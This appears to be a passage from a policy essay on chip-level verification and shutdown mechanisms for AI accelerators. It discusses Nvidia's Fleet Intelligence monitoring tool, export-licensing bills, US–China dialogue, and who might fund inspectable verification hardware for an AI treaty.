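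Openness does even less to answer objections to a power that the manufacturer or a government has announced. Suppose Foster's licensing bill becomes law and a Malaysian cloud company buys accelerators with a fully published control chip. Its engineers could confirm that the accelerators stop when the licence expires and that nothing else can trigger a shutdown, but the US government could still stop their data centre by withholding a licence. To meet the company's objection to that power, the designers would have to leave out the function or give the company's own government a say in its use.

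A licence that several states must sign is one way to share control. A first treaty that requires only recording and checking would let the prover accept the chip without giving its rival a way to switch it off.

Governments could introduce a shutdown function sooner than an open chip. Petrie and Aarne think a firmware update might be enough to make existing accelerators require regular authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator. Buyers could then have the function they fear years before anyone offers them hardware they can inspect. If that happens, they may associate all verification chips with foreign control.

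### What Nvidia now offers

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Responding to a similar letter from trade associations, CAIS Action Fund said the industry wanted proof on a global scale while opposing the deployment that could supply it. Foster says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet the requirements. According to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article, the representatives put nothing in writing and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster supports the bill, so his account alone would be weak evidence.

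Nvidia's later conduct is better evidence. It announced the Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign cloud providers on 30 November, while under scrutiny over its export compliance. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the company will also keep checking in person that chips are still where they were delivered. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalties will be, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

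Nvidia has published the source code of the Fleet Intelligence agent "for auditability". The agent is a small program that customers install on each server to send data to Nvidia's cloud service. It can read data but cannot change the server's settings, and customers can save sample output locally to see what it collects. However, the signed measurements that prove a GPU is genuine come from Nvidia's closed hardware, and Nvidia's own service checks them. Fleet Intelligence does not support this check, called attestation, on the H100 or other GPUs of its generation.

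A customer can check what the monitoring program sends, but not the hardware that produces the measurements. The tool has no declared ability to disable a GPU, which is consistent with Reber's position on kill switches. It is less consistent with his defence of phone features on the grounds that they are optional, because the cloud providers concerned can no longer refuse the tool.

### Who would have to act first

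Diplomacy has not yet created a clear demand for verification hardware. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two countries agreed in September 2026 on a channel for AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. Neither requires a verification chip. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published the same month, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI promised to do the same. This commitment relies on people rather than chips, and a rival state would hardly accept evaluators chosen by an American company as proof that the company was keeping to a treaty.

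American export policy may also reduce the leverage available to a treaty. Another measure in the defence bill, the AI Overwatch Act, is meant to stop sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. If China trains its models on Chinese accelerators, a condition on American exports will not get verification chips installed beside them, so China would have to require its own manufacturers to cooperate. For the older Nvidia accelerators already in China, the parties would need a device they could retrofit.

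Accelerator manufacturers have the technical access but little reason to act first. IFP argues that no company has all the necessary skills, resources and incentives, since much of the benefit would go to the public. Cloud companies could replace network cards and ask their suppliers for open security blocks, as Microsoft and Google reportedly planned to do with Caliptra. But a cloud company that acted alone would bear the cost without knowing whether any government would accept the resulting evidence.

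Export licensing could give manufacturers a commercial reason to publish the designs of their security mechanisms. Richard Rudometkin of International Computer Concepts, an American server company with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped customers get approval for GPUs. Huizenga's version of the Act would have the Commerce Department consider looser export rules for products with security mechanisms. The department could offer more favourable terms for mechanisms with inspectable designs.

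Governments are therefore the most likely to have to move first, by paying for a prototype and promising those who use it something in return. If the Act passes, the Commerce Department's public consultation in the first half of 2027 would be an early opportunity where American export controls are concerned. For a chip to be used under a treaty, Chinese engineers would need to be involved from the specification stage onwards, before an American standard fixes who holds the keys and what the chip can switch off.
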